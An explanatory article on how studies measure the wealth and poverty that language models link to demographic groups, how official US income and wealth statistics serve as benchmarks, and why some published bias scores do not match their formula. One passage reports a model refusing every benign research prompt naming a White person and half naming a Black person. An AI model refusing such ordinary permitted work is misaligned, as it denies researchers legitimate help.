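# Comparing the wealth and income that language models associate with demographic groups with official statistics

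## What a demographic prompt is and what it is compared with

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, continue text. Given the words "In the property market, women are often seen as", a model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including "poor" and "wealthy". Replacing "women" with "men" or "widowed people" changes the probabilities. Researchers use such sentences to find out which groups a model associates with wealth and which with poverty. Some then compare the results with statistics on the same groups from census bureaus, labour departments and central banks.

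A demographic prompt is a text that names or signals a social group and leaves the model to supply an attribute, such as financial status. Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, built close to a million of them, including the property-market sentence. They wrote 50 templates with ChatGPT's help, varied the wording to get 843, and inserted 1,135 terms for the group. The terms covered genders, marital statuses, races, religions, combinations of these, and first names. For the last word, they prepared nine words meaning poor ("broke", "needy", "low-paid") and nine meaning rich ("affluent", "well-off", "well-paid"). They used neutral phrases such as "these people" as a baseline.

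Arzaghi and colleagues call the poverty words' share of the two lists' combined probability the poverty association ratio. In Falcon, a 2023 model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, this ratio was about 60 percent when the slot held a neutral phrase, 68 percent with female terms, and 53 percent with male terms. Falcon is old and small by 2026 standards, but the procedure works on any model whose probabilities a researcher can read.

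### From probabilities to text

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the program on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and keep adjusting it to give more probability to the word that actually follows. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one.) *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes the target of this training as the proportion of times each possible next word follows a given run of words in the training text. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model completing "The study found that" might give 8 percent to "participants", 6 percent to "women", 5 percent to "men" and ever smaller amounts to thousands of other words. If writers have often put "poor" after "widows are", the model will tend to give "poor" a high probability there, whether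 or not widows are poor.

The program writes by picking one word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It can always pick the most likely word, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Suppose a model gives "poor" a probability of 70 percent and "wealthy" 30 percent. At temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, sampling produces "poor" in about 70 of 100 sentences. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so "poor" appears in about 84. Always picking the most likely word produces "poor" in all 100. A researcher who only counts finished sentences could therefore report 70, 84 or 100 percent for the same model, depending on how the program picks words.

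A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Companies then train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

The extra training also tends to narrow what a model produces. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. Raising the temperature would not have helped much, because gaps as wide as some they measured would need a setting near 17, and the maximum was 2.

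They also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match with the requested distribution and 1 a complete mismatch. The base models averaged about 0.2, and the tuned ones between 0.34 and 0.54. A similar pattern appears in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which had models choose numbers and found a narrower spread of answers after tuning in every pair it measured.

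### What counts as financial status

Researchers in this field often refer to socioeconomic status, the social and economic position of a person or group. *The AI Gap* (2025) lists its usual components as income, education, occupation and wealth. Income is money received over a period, and wealth is assets minus debts at one point in time. Some social scientists combine all four components into one score. *A growing socioeconomic divide*, a study of economic distress in the United States after the Great Recession, averaged scores for the education and occupation of respondents and their spouses, their household income and their net assets, and then ranked everyone from lowest to highest. Because this measure is relative, a household can get richer and still fall in the ranking.

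People often rank higher on some of these ingredients than on others. A retired teacher with a paid-off house may have a small income, a fair amount of wealth and a university degree. Demographic prompts tend not to separate the ingredients clearly. In the list that Arzaghi and colleagues used, "low-paid" concerns income and "bankrupt" concerns debts, while "miserable" need not concern money at all. A salary in an invented profile is income, but the label "upper-class" could be based on any of the four. This ambiguity makes it harder to choose an official benchmark, the census, labour or household-finance figure that a researcher compares with the model's output. There is an obvious benchmark for a salary, but the choice for "poor" and "rich" is partly arbitrary.

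### Three ways to draw out an answer

The procedure that draws an answer from a model is called elicitation, and studies of this subject use three main kinds.

Arzaghi and colleagues tested the property-market sentence by reading word probabilities, using a different procedure for each type of model. Falcon and most current models process text from left to right, so the researchers computed the probability of each complete sentence and corrected for its length. BERT, a 2018 model from Google, was trained to fill a gap using the words on both sides, so they could read the probability of each word in the gap directly. This method requires no sampling, so temperature does not narrow the outputs. The drawback is that researchers cannot get these probabilities from many commercial models.

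A researcher can also ask a model a direct question. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten American datasets, including the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for income and the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances for assets and debts. Its worked example is about marijuana use, but the same calculation applies to income and wealth. The prompt reads "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" and offers A for yes and B for no. If the model gives A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.03, the implied rate of marijuana use among 16-year-olds is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25 percent. Models can favour an answer because of its position in the list, so the researchers reorder the options and average the results.

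The other version directly asks for the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana and offers answers in bands of five percentage points. The midpoint of the band the model selects becomes its estimate. This version treats the model as a source of facts about the population, whereas the first treats the model's answers as if the population had given them.

In open generation, the researcher asks the model for a piece of writing and reads the attribute off the result. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models for 200-word descriptions of people, each followed by a list of attributes in which the model had to choose lower-class, middle-class or upper-class. They counted the labels. When the prompt described the person as a Baby Boomer, GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, chose middle-class in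 all 50 descriptions. Given what Jang and colleagues found, the model may have repeated its most likely answer rather than estimated that every Baby Boomer is middle-class.

In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) named an occupation in the prompt instead of a demographic group ("Generate a profile for: <CAREER TERM> in the United States"). The model filled in gender, ethnicity and salary together, generating more than 1.5 million profiles across 41 occupations. Because the group is part of the output, researchers must sort the profiles by group before they can compare salaries.

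Predicting people's income from their own writing is a different task with a similar name. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used the status updates of 2,623 Americans, and its predictions correlated at about 0.41 with the incomes those people reported.

### Stating the group or hinting at it

The cue in a demographic prompt can be explicit, as in "Write a 200 word description of a Hispanic man", or implicit, as in "Write a 200 word description of Juan", which leaves the model to infer the group from the name. Dialect can also be an implicit cue, though most of the work on finances uses names.

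An implicit cue, such as a name, works only if the model associates it with the intended group. Arzaghi and colleagues tested this with names including Emily, Brad, Keisha and Jamal. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, identified the gender correctly for every name and the race for 83 percent. GPT-2, from 2019, identified the race correctly half the time, about as often as guessing would. So if GPT-2 treats Emily and Keisha alike, that is only weak evidence that it treats racial groups alike.

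Names also carry more than a researcher may intend. Wang and colleagues took theirs from an analysis of babies born in New York City between 2011 and 2016, choosing the names most concentrated in one ethnic group. The analysis scored each name by an index:

1 − (W² + H² + B² + A²)

where the letters stand for the shares of babies with that name who are White, Hispanic, Black and Asian. A name spread evenly over the four groups scores 0.75, and a name that only one group uses scores 0. The lowest-scoring names for White babies had an odd effect. In all four models, between 72 and 82 percent of the people described under them came out Jewish, whereas GPT-4o mini made every person Christian when the prompt said "White" in so many words. The likeliest explanation is that the names most exclusive to White babies in New York are Jewish ones. A study that used them to measure how models link White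 people with wealth would in part be measuring something else.

Explicit cues also have a drawback, because they show the model what is being tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused every prompt from Wang and colleagues that stated the person was White, and half of those that stated the person was Black. Even when a model answers, the cue can change the result. GPT-4o mini labelled every Baby Boomer middle-class when the prompt stated the generation. When the prompt instead gave only a name typical of that generation, the model answered middle-class 66 percent of the time and lower-class otherwise.

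### What the answer should be compared with

Falcon's poverty share was 15 percentage points higher for female terms than for male terms. Judging that gap requires a reference to compare it with. Wang and colleagues distinguish an ideal reference, which people choose because they think it right, from an empirical one, which comes from data. They add that matching the data may be undesirable where the data reflect an injustice. Van der Linden and colleagues likewise treat the labour statistics they use as a description of the workforce, not as a goal.

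There are four views on what, if anything, the output should be compared with. Arzaghi and colleagues hold that an unbiased model links every group equally to wealth and to poverty (the equal-association standard), so for them the right gap is zero and no census is needed. The population-match standard compares the output with the official benchmark and counts a gap as an error only where it differs from the measured one. Others reply that a high probability for "poor" after "women" reflects how people write. They see it as an association, not a belief about women's finances that a statistic could confirm or refute. The last view considers only what happens to individuals. It requires that two people who differ only in group membership get the same advice or decision (the equal-treatment standard), so it compares the model's answer about one person with its answer about the other.

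Two studies make that last comparison. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) gave models matched résumés that differed only in identity cues and asked for salary estimates. The male version got the higher average in all 60 combinations of group, model and persona, by roughly 1 to 3 percent. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked models what salary to request in a negotiation, and the recommended sums differed significantly in more than 27 percent of the pairs of personas compared. Both results count as failures of equal treatment whatever the official figures are. The standards can also conflict. A model whose invented salaries exactly reproduced the measured pay gap between men and women would satisfy the population-match standard, but it would violate equal treatment if an employer used those salaries to set offers for an equally qualified man and woman.

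## What official income and wealth figures measure

Under the population-match standard, a researcher compares the gap between groups in a model's output with a measured gap. Official US statistics include several such gaps, and they differ widely. The median income of Black households is about 65 percent of that of white households, but their median wealth is about 11 percent. If a model's descriptions put Black households at 40 percent of the white level, the model exaggerates the gap when the benchmark is income and understates it when the benchmark is wealth.

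### The main American surveys

The largest of these surveys is the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million addresses a year. It records the income of each adult and of the household, together with age, sex, race, marital status and occupation. Its size makes it useful for states, cities and small groups, and the bureau pools five years of answers where one year yields too few. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Median Household Income Increased for Most Race and Hispanic Origin Groups* (2026) compared the latest pooled figures, for 2020 to 2024, with those for 2005 to 2009. Adjusted for inflation, household income had risen for nearly every group in most states, but it had fallen among non-Hispanic White households in five states. This survey is the one to use when a prompt names a state, although it does not measure net worth.

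The Current Population Survey is much smaller, sampling about 60,000 households a month. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Every spring, interviewers add questions about income in the previous calendar year, and the Census Bureau reports the results in September. The latest report, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026), puts median household income in 2025 at $87,460. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the survey's questions on usual weekly pay to publish median earnings of full-time workers by sex, race and occupation. Those tables are the natural benchmark for salaries in invented profiles, such as that of an American nurse.

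Most people who need wealth figures use the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve has sponsored in its modern form every three years since 1989. Interviewers ask families what they own and what they owe. People who live alone count as families, so the unit is close to a Census household. The Federal Reserve published the results of the 2025 round in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (October 2026). The round consisted of 4,367 interviews, according to a Bureaucracy Times blog post, *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026). The Fed uses tax records to pick part of the sample, because a random sample of that size would contain very few rich families. The survey gives good national medians for large groups, but it is too small to do so for most states or occupations.

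The Survey of Income and Program Participation, a second official source on wealth, follows the same people over time. In July 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) used it to publish national and state tables of household wealth in 2024 by demographic and household characteristics.

The surveys agree fairly well when they measure the same thing. For 2024, the Current Population Survey put median household income at $83,730. The American Community Survey put it at $81,604, the figure that Every Texan's *New Census Data Reflect Rising Challenges in Texas* used to compare Texas with the country. The Fed's 2025 survey, which also asked about income in 2024, gave $82,200. These figures are within a few percent of each other, even though the surveys adjust for prices slightly differently. The differences are much larger when researchers change what they measure.

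Official statistics define income in several ways. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* reports money income, which is cash income before tax and excludes benefits in kind such as food assistance. The 2025 median was $87,460 before tax and $76,060 after tax. The Federal Reserve also counts capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, which matter a great deal for the highest-income households.

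### Income against wealth

*Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026) reports the Census Bureau's household incomes for 2025 by race and Hispanic origin. *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) gives the matching net worth figures from the Federal Reserve's survey.

| Household group | Median income, 2025 | As a share of the white figure | Median net worth, 2025 | As a share of the white figure |
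|---|---|---|---|---|
| White* | $91,930 | 100% | $332,100 | 100% |
| Black | $59,980 | 65% | $36,800 | 11% |
| Hispanic | $73,260 | 80% | $79,600 | 24% |
| Asian | $126,300 | 137% | $677,600 | 204% |
| All | $87,460 | 95% | $215,900 | 65% |

*The income figure includes Hispanic white households and the net worth figure excludes them.

Median household income is $59,980 for Black households and $91,930 for white households. The Black median is therefore 35 percent lower than the white median (a ratio of 0.65), and the white median is 53 percent higher than the Black median (a ratio of 1.53). A researcher who compares "35 percent less" from an official table with "53 percent more" from a model's answer could mistake two descriptions of the same gap for a disagreement.

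The same calculation for wealth gives a ratio of 0.11 (36,800 / 332,100), or 9.0 when inverted. Wealth builds up over a lifetime and passes between generations, so today's wealth gap partly reflects past gaps in income, home ownership and inheritance. Renting also makes a large difference. According to Bureaucracy Times, the median family that rents has a net worth of $10,600.

The gaps between other groups also depend on the measure. Hispanic households have a median income 22 percent higher than that of Black households, but more than twice the net worth. Asian households rank highest on both measures, with 37 percent more income and 104 percent more wealth than white households.

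A study that uses the word "poor" could also use the poverty rate as a benchmark. This rate is the share of people below an income threshold, so it can move differently from the median income. Contreras notes that the Hispanic poverty rate fell to a record low of 13.9 percent in 2025, although Hispanic households' median income did not change significantly. There are two national poverty rates. The official one, 10.2 percent, is based mainly on cash income before tax. The supplemental one, 13.1 percent, accounts for taxes, government benefits, housing, work costs and medical costs.

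### Households and people

Demographic prompts usually name people ("women", "a Hispanic man"), but the best-known income figures describe households. The U.S. Census Bureau classifies a household by one member, the householder, a person who owns or rents the home, alone or with others. The bureau's *Median Income of Non-Hispanic White Households Increased* (2024) applies this rule to its figures by race. If a Black woman and a white man own a house together, all of their income counts under the race of whichever one the survey lists as the householder.

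Household income also depends on how many members have an income. Suppose the typical household in one group has two workers earning $50,000 each, and the typical household in another has one worker earning $70,000. The first group has higher household income, $100,000 against $70,000, but lower pay per worker. A model that gave people in the second group higher salaries would be right about individual pay but appear to contradict the official household figures.

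The problem is worst for comparisons between women and men. A married couple's household income doesn't show the difference between the spouses, but their personal earnings do. The Institute for Policy Studies reports from Census data that, among people who worked full-time all year, women's median earnings were 80.9 percent of men's in 2024, down from 82.7 percent in 2023. More women than men work part-time or have no paid job, so the gap in personal income among all adults is wider. The full-time figure suits a prompt about two full-time engineers, while the gap among all adults is a better match for a prompt about "women" in general.

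Wealth is harder than income to attribute to individuals. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances measures the assets and debts of a family, so it counts a couple's house and savings together. A comparison of women's and men's net worth based on the survey can therefore cover only people who live without a partner, unless researchers choose a rule for dividing couples' property.

The U.S. Census Bureau's main income table has no row for widowed people, one of the groups Arzaghi and colleagues included. The table is arranged by type of household: married couples, female householders with no spouse present, male householders with no spouse present, and "nonfamily" households headed by a woman or a man. A widow who lives alone is in a nonfamily household. If she shares her home with a grown son, she becomes a female householder with no spouse present, in the same row as divorced and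 never-married mothers. If the son owns the home, she may not be the householder. A researcher who wants a figure for widows has to calculate it from the individual survey records, which include marital status.

### Means, medians and age

The median is the middle value, with half of households above it and half below. The mean is the total divided by the number of households, and a few very large values can raise it. Five households with incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $800,000 have a median of $60,000 and a mean of $200,000.

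In the Fed's 2025 survey, the median family income was $82,200 and the mean was $145,200. A model asked for the "average" American family income could correctly give either figure. Between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, the median rose 7 percent after inflation, while the mean fell 6 percent. Bureaucracy Times attributes the fall in the mean to the highest-income families. Mean income in the top tenth dropped 14 percent, and without the top 1 percent of families, the overall mean fell only 1 percent. The 2022 survey had asked about income in 2021, a year of exceptionally large capital gains.

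The agencies mostly publish medians, so the median salary in a batch of invented profiles is a better match for their figures than the mean.

Some publications report a group's total wealth, which depends on how many households the group has. The New York Fed's *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators*, for instance, list each racial group's share of national wealth alongside its share of households. Dividing a group's total wealth by its number of households adjusts for size, but the result is still a mean.

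Age matters most for wealth. *Median Net Worth by Age, According to the Fed* (Beren, 2026) lists a median of $33,000 for families headed by someone under 35, $155,600 at 35 to 44, $253,700 at 45 to 54, $411,900 at 55 to 64, $431,300 at 65 to 74, and $504,900 at 75 and over. The oldest group also gained the most, 37 percent in three years, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*.

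Racial and ethnic groups differ in age, and the Hispanic population is much younger than the non-Hispanic White population. Age differences alone can produce a large gap in average wealth. Suppose every household under 35 has $33,000 and every household aged 55 to 64 has $411,900, whatever its group. If group A has 30 percent young households and 70 percent older ones, its average is $298,230. If group B has 60 percent young and 40 percent older, its average is $184,560. Group B's average is 38 percent lower, even though households of the same age have the same wealth in both groups.

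Whether to adjust for age depends on the prompt. If the prompt mentions only the group, the unadjusted figure describes the people it refers to. If it mentions a 40-year-old, the comparison should be between people of about 40. Age also makes it hard to guess how well off widowed people are. Most are old, and old people have the most wealth, but a widow no longer has a partner's income or pension.

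### The year and the price level

Prompts about demographic groups seldom give a date, and some official gaps change quickly. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *The Racial Gap in Median Income in the United States Is Expanding* (2025) calculated that Black households had 65.2 percent of the median income of non-Hispanic White households in 2022, 63.4 percent in 2023 and 60.5 percent in 2024. A model whose answers implied 63 percent would slightly understate the gap in 2024 and overstate it in 2022.

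The ratio of white to Black median household net worth changed more, rising from 6.4 in 2022 to 9.0 in 2025. DeSilver's figures, all in 2025 dollars, show the Black median falling from $49,100 to $36,800 over those years and the white median rising from $311,900 to $332,100. The order of groups can also change over a longer period. Black households had a higher median net worth than Hispanic households in 1998, 2001 and 2004. The two medians were equal at $33,000 in 2007, and by 2025 the Hispanic median was more than double the Black one. Text from the early 2000s that described Hispanic households as less wealthy than Black households was accurate at the time, and a model may have trained on it.

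Part of any change between surveys is due to chance. For all families together, Bureaucracy Times quotes standard errors (the uncertainty from interviewing only a sample) of $8,200 for median net worth in 2022 and $6,400 in 2025. The standard error of the change is therefore about $10,400, more than twice the $4,800 rise that the Fed reported. A median for one racial group is based on only part of the 4,367 interviews, so its standard error is larger relative to the median. This makes the exact fall in Black wealth uncertain, but it does not cast doubt on the finding that the wealth gap is much larger than the income gap, because median white wealth was more than six times median Black wealth in all thirteen surveys from 1989 to 2025.

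Two official sources can also seem to contradict each other because they cover different years. The Fed found that the median income of Black families fell between its 2022 and 2025 surveys, which covered income in 2021 and 2024. Contreras reports a 4.8 percent rise for Black households between 2024 and 2025.

Inflation adjustment is a smaller source of confusion. The Census Bureau first published the median household income for 2023 as $80,610. A year later, its *Median Income of Asian and Hispanic Households Rose From 2023 to 2024* (2025) gave it as $82,690, which is the same income restated in 2024 dollars. The adjustment does not affect ratios between groups in a single year, but anyone checking a dollar amount from a model needs to know which year's dollars the benchmark uses.

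Which year's figures to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. A test of whether a model learned the statistics should use figures released before its training data ends. A model whose data ends in 2024, for example, could not have been trained on the Fed's October 2026 report. The newest figures are better for testing whether the output describes people correctly now, though a model can fail that test just because its training data predates them.

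### Groups that official categories do not match

In the Census Bureau's tables, "Hispanic" includes people of any race, so a Hispanic white household appears in both the white row and the Hispanic row. A separate row covers "White, not Hispanic". The $91,930 in Contreras's article must be for the wider white group, because the figure for non-Hispanic white households was already $92,530 in 2024 and white incomes rose another 3 percent after that.

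Mixing the two definitions of "white" can create a false trend. Under the wider definition, which includes Hispanic white people, Black household incomes rose 4.8 percent and white household incomes 3 percent between 2024 and 2025. This implies that the Black median rose from about 64 percent of the white median to 65 percent. Comparing the 2025 figure with the 2024 ratio for non-Hispanic White households, 60.5 percent, would make the gap appear to narrow by 4.5 points instead of about one. In a prompt, "white people" may or may not include Hispanic people, so researchers can reasonably use either definition as long as they use the same one throughout.

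Official income and wealth figures do not cover religion. American law forbids the Census Bureau to make anyone answer a question about religious belief, and its income surveys do not ask one. Researchers who prompt models about religious groups must therefore rely on private surveys, chiefly the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study. The 2023–24 edition surveyed nearly 37,000 adults and asked them to place their family income in a band. It is a weaker benchmark than the official figures because a religion with 1 percent of the adult population would supply only about 370 people, and bands show a median only roughly. The lack of official data on religion also affects prompts that never mention it. When Wang and colleagues used distinctively white names, the models mostly described Jewish people, so the income of white households was no longer an obvious comparison.

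Official earnings tables also omit small groups within an occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish median earnings for a group, such as women in one trade, if it represents fewer than 50,000 workers. In an occupation with 300,000 full-time workers, 12 percent of them women, the 36,000 women fall below the threshold, so the table gives medians for all workers and for men but a dash for women. The threshold reflects the survey's sample size. The survey uses about 60,000 households to represent more than 130 million, so each worker in it represents roughly 2,000 others, and 50,000 workers correspond to about two dozen people surveyed in any one month.

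Official earnings tables show a dash instead of a figure where a group is rare in a job, such as women in building trades or men who teach small children. Stereotypes might affect a language model's invented salaries most in these cases, so a comparison limited to published figures could miss the largest errors. Pooling five years of answers from the American Community Survey can fill some of the gaps, but the data are older and the survey defines earnings somewhat differently.

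"Indigenous people" is even harder to match to official figures because the phrase isn't specific to one country. It could refer to Native Americans, Aboriginal Australians, the Māori of New Zealand or the Adivasi peoples of India, who live in different economies and whose governments count them differently. Even for the United States alone, the wealth data are limited. A group with 1 percent of families would supply about 44 of the Fed's 4,367 interviews if the sample were proportional. The New York Fed's wealth indicators combine American Indian households with Asian and Pacific Islander households. Asian households make up most of that group and have the highest median wealth in the country, so researchers can learn almost nothing about American Indians' wealth from its total.

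What official statistics leave out also varies by country. India's main official source on work and earnings is the Periodic Labour Force Survey. Many women in farming families tend animals, process crops or sew between household tasks. If an interviewer records a woman's main activity as domestic duties, the survey may not count her as part of the labour force. A further question about secondary work identifies some, but not all, of these women. Others are recorded as unpaid helpers in a family business, so they count as employed but have no earnings of their own. Average earnings for Indian women and men therefore cover only people with earnings. If a model gives "women in India" a much lower income than men, it may exaggerate the gap among earners but still be close to the gap among all adults.

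## The view that a fair model links no group to wealth or poverty

Under the equal-association standard, the right gap between groups is zero, so applying it requires no income or wealth statistics. Arzaghi and colleagues published the main test of this standard in October 2024.

### Why a model should presume nothing about money

Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications. Each file contains the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. If the model is also more likely to describe applicants as poor when they are women or divorced, it adds an assumption that nothing in the file supports. Once the bank knows an applicant's own finances, the average for divorced people adds little, and if the income is missing, the bank can ask for it. This view is consistent with the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include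 sex, marital status, race and religion, the four categories that Arzaghi and colleagues tested.

Critics of this standard say that some groups are poorer than others, and that a model trained on text about the world will learn this. Supporters answer that the gaps are a product of injustice, because past discrimination in jobs and housing left some families with less to pass on. A model that learns the gap and then influences who gets a mortgage helps to reproduce it in the next generation. Singh, Keshari and colleagues make this argument in *Born With a Silver Spoon?* (2024). They accept that models may partly mirror real data, but they object to "excusing bias as a mere reflection of reality", because developers choose what a model is for and its use can amplify the inequality it learned.

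Another argument for correcting the model itself is practical. Many lenders and employers build on the same few models, so an assumption in one model can affect many decisions. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should share the work of removing such assumptions instead of leaving it to the companies that use the model. They distinguish intrinsic bias (lopsided associations inside a model) from extrinsic bias (unequal results in a task such as approving loans). The practical argument works only if reducing intrinsic bias also reduces extrinsic bias, which they tested.

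The standard counts flattering associations as bias too. An earlier benchmark, StereoSet, measured how often a model chose a stereotype over its opposite. Arzaghi and colleagues borrowed its scoring method but penalised a lean towards either wealth or poverty. A model that always linked Jewish people with wealth would score as badly on their test as one that always linked Muslims with poverty.

### How the test works

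The 2024 study is now a piece of history. It tested BERT, GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter versions of Falcon and Llama 2, and its figures cannot stand in for the chatbots of 2026. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

Small changes of wording can alter a model's answer, so Arzaghi and colleagues varied their 50 original templates in several ways. They made 250 new templates by replacing the adverb "often" with five others, and another 100 by putting "all" or "some of" before the group. They made 145 by shortening or reordering sentences, 200 by changing the grammatical number, tense or voice, and the last 98 with a paraphrasing program. The 1,135 terms they inserted consist of 38 single groups, 17 neutral phrases, 88 first names and 992 combinations such as "divorced Latino fathers". Inserting every term into each of the 843 templates, including the originals, gives 956,805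 sentences.

The replacement adverbs cause a problem. Three of the five were "not often", "never" and "rarely", so 150 templates, or 18 percent, deny the description. If a model completes "women are rarely seen as" with "poor", the resulting sentence is favourable about women's finances, but the method still counts the word towards poverty. The method would therefore understate the gaps between groups for a model that takes the negation into account.

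The full lists of words for poor and rich were:

- **Poor:** poor, broke, bankrupt, needy, miserable, beggars, low-paid, cheap, unsuccessful
- **Rich:** rich, wealthy, well-off, affluent, prosperous, loaded, well-paid, luxury, successful

The researchers calculated three numbers. The first is the poverty association ratio (PAR):

PAR = P(poor) / (P(poor) + P(rich))

A PAR of 0 means that all of the two lists' combined probability goes to the wealth words, and a PAR of 1 means that all of it goes to the poverty words. The coherence score checks whether the model prefers words that make sense in the sentence, such as "wealthy", to words that do not, such as "apple":

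coherence = P(relevant) / (P(relevant) + P(irrelevant))

The EquiLexi score combines the two:

EquiLexi = coherence × min(PAR, 1 − PAR) / 0.5

The "min" picks the smaller of the two shares, so the score falls whether the model favors poverty words or wealth words. In an invented example, a model completing "In the property market, widowed people are often seen as" gives the nine poverty words a total probability of 0.06, the nine wealth words 0.02, and the irrelevant words 0.02. PAR is 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75. Coherence is 0.08 / 0.10, or 0.8. The smaller share is 0.25, so the EquiLexi score is 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.4.

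The PAR leaves out the remaining 0.90 of the probability, which belongs to all other words. With a PAR of 0.75, the model would therefore usually write one of those other words, rather than call widowed people poor three times out of four. Arzaghi and colleagues overlook this when they say that their highest PAR, 0.885, means a model tags a group as poor 88.5 percent of the time.

The study compares the real models with three hypothetical ones. An ideal model has perfect coherence and a PAR of 0.5, so it scores 1. A fully biased model has a PAR of 0 or 1 and scores 0. A model that picks words at random has a coherence of 0.5 and a PAR of 0.5, and scores 0.5.

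### Which groups the models linked with poverty

Falcon and Llama 2 had large gaps between groups in every category. The table gives the terms with the highest and lowest PAR in each.

| Category | Falcon, highest | Falcon, lowest | Llama 2, highest | Llama 2, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | woman, 0.799 | man, 0.465 | woman, 0.765 | man, 0.434 |
| Marital status | divorced, 0.757 | married, 0.349 | divorced, 0.765 | married, 0.376 |
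| Race | Indigenous, 0.825 | White, 0.234 | Latino, 0.861 | White, 0.270 |
| Religion | Muslim, 0.720 | Jewish, 0.415 | Muslim, 0.742 | Jewish, 0.433 |
| Marital status, race and gender together | widowed Indigenous woman, 0.867 | common-law White man, 0.238 | divorced Indigenous mother, 0.885 | married White man, 0.384 |

GPT-2 had smaller gaps, with its PAR for race ranging from 0.592 for "White" to 0.674 for "mixed-race". BERT had almost no gaps, as its figures for race were all between 0.451 and 0.463.

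BERT nearly meets the equal-association standard. But a model whose output didn't depend on the group at all would meet it exactly, so equal figures can be a sign that a model has learned little about the groups. Arzaghi and colleagues consider this possibility because BERT's coherence score was 0.877, while the other three models scored at least 0.998. They also suggest that BERT learned fewer stereotypes because its training text, books and Wikipedia, was cleaner than the open web. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

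They also conclude that combining attributes amplifies bias. The GPT-2 results support this, but the evidence from the two larger models is mixed. In Llama 2, the gap in PAR between the highest and lowest race terms was 0.591. Adding marital status and gender reduced the gap to 0.501, because "married White man" had a higher PAR than "White" alone. In Falcon, the gap grew slightly, from 0.591 to 0.629. Some growth is likely in any case, because the extremes come from 768 combinations instead of eight race terms. Race seems to account for most of the gap in Falcon, where "Indigenous" had a PAR of 0.825 and "Indigenous woman" 0.826.

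The gaps were much smaller when the sentence used a first name instead of stating the group. When the sentence stated race and gender, Falcon's average PAR was 0.341 for white men and 0.677 for women of other races, a gap of 0.336. With names typical of the same groups, the figures were 0.436 and 0.524, a gap of 0.088. Llama 2's gap fell from 0.271 to 0.081. This may be partly because the models didn't always recognise the group. Falcon identified the race correctly for 74 percent of the names. The smaller gaps matter more for lending and hiring, because an application nearly always includes a name and rarely includes a sentence about the applicant's race.

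### The claim that models do worse than chance

Arzaghi and colleagues report that most of their EquiLexi scores fall below 0.5, the score of a model that picks words at random, but their formula does not reproduce this result. For the gender terms in Falcon, they print a coherence of 0.998 and a PAR of 0.601. The formula gives 0.998 × (1 − 0.601) / 0.5, or about 0.80, but the printed score is 0.400.

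All 24 printed scores for the real models are lower than the formula's result. The table shows the scores for all groups together and for the neutral phrases.

| Model | All groups, as printed | All groups, by the formula | Neutral phrases, as printed | Neutral phrases, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.389 | 0.743 | 0.396 | 0.807 |
| Llama 2 | 0.398 | 0.733 | 0.413 | 0.795 |
| GPT-2 | 0.508 | 0.874 | 0.510 | 0.803 |
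| BERT | 0.760 | 0.803 | 0.740 | 0.788 |

A forgotten factor of two would roughly explain the scores for Falcon and Llama 2, but not those for GPT-2 or BERT. More likely, the researchers scored each sentence separately and then averaged the scores. Suppose a model has perfect coherence and a PAR of 0.9 in half of its sentences and 0.3 in the other half. Its average PAR is 0.6, which gives a score of 0.8. Scored separately, the sentences get 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The second method gives a lower result because a lean towards poverty in one sentence no longer cancels a lean towards wealth in another. Arzaghi and colleagues do not say which method they used, and the conference version of their paper has the same scores and the same claim as the preprint.

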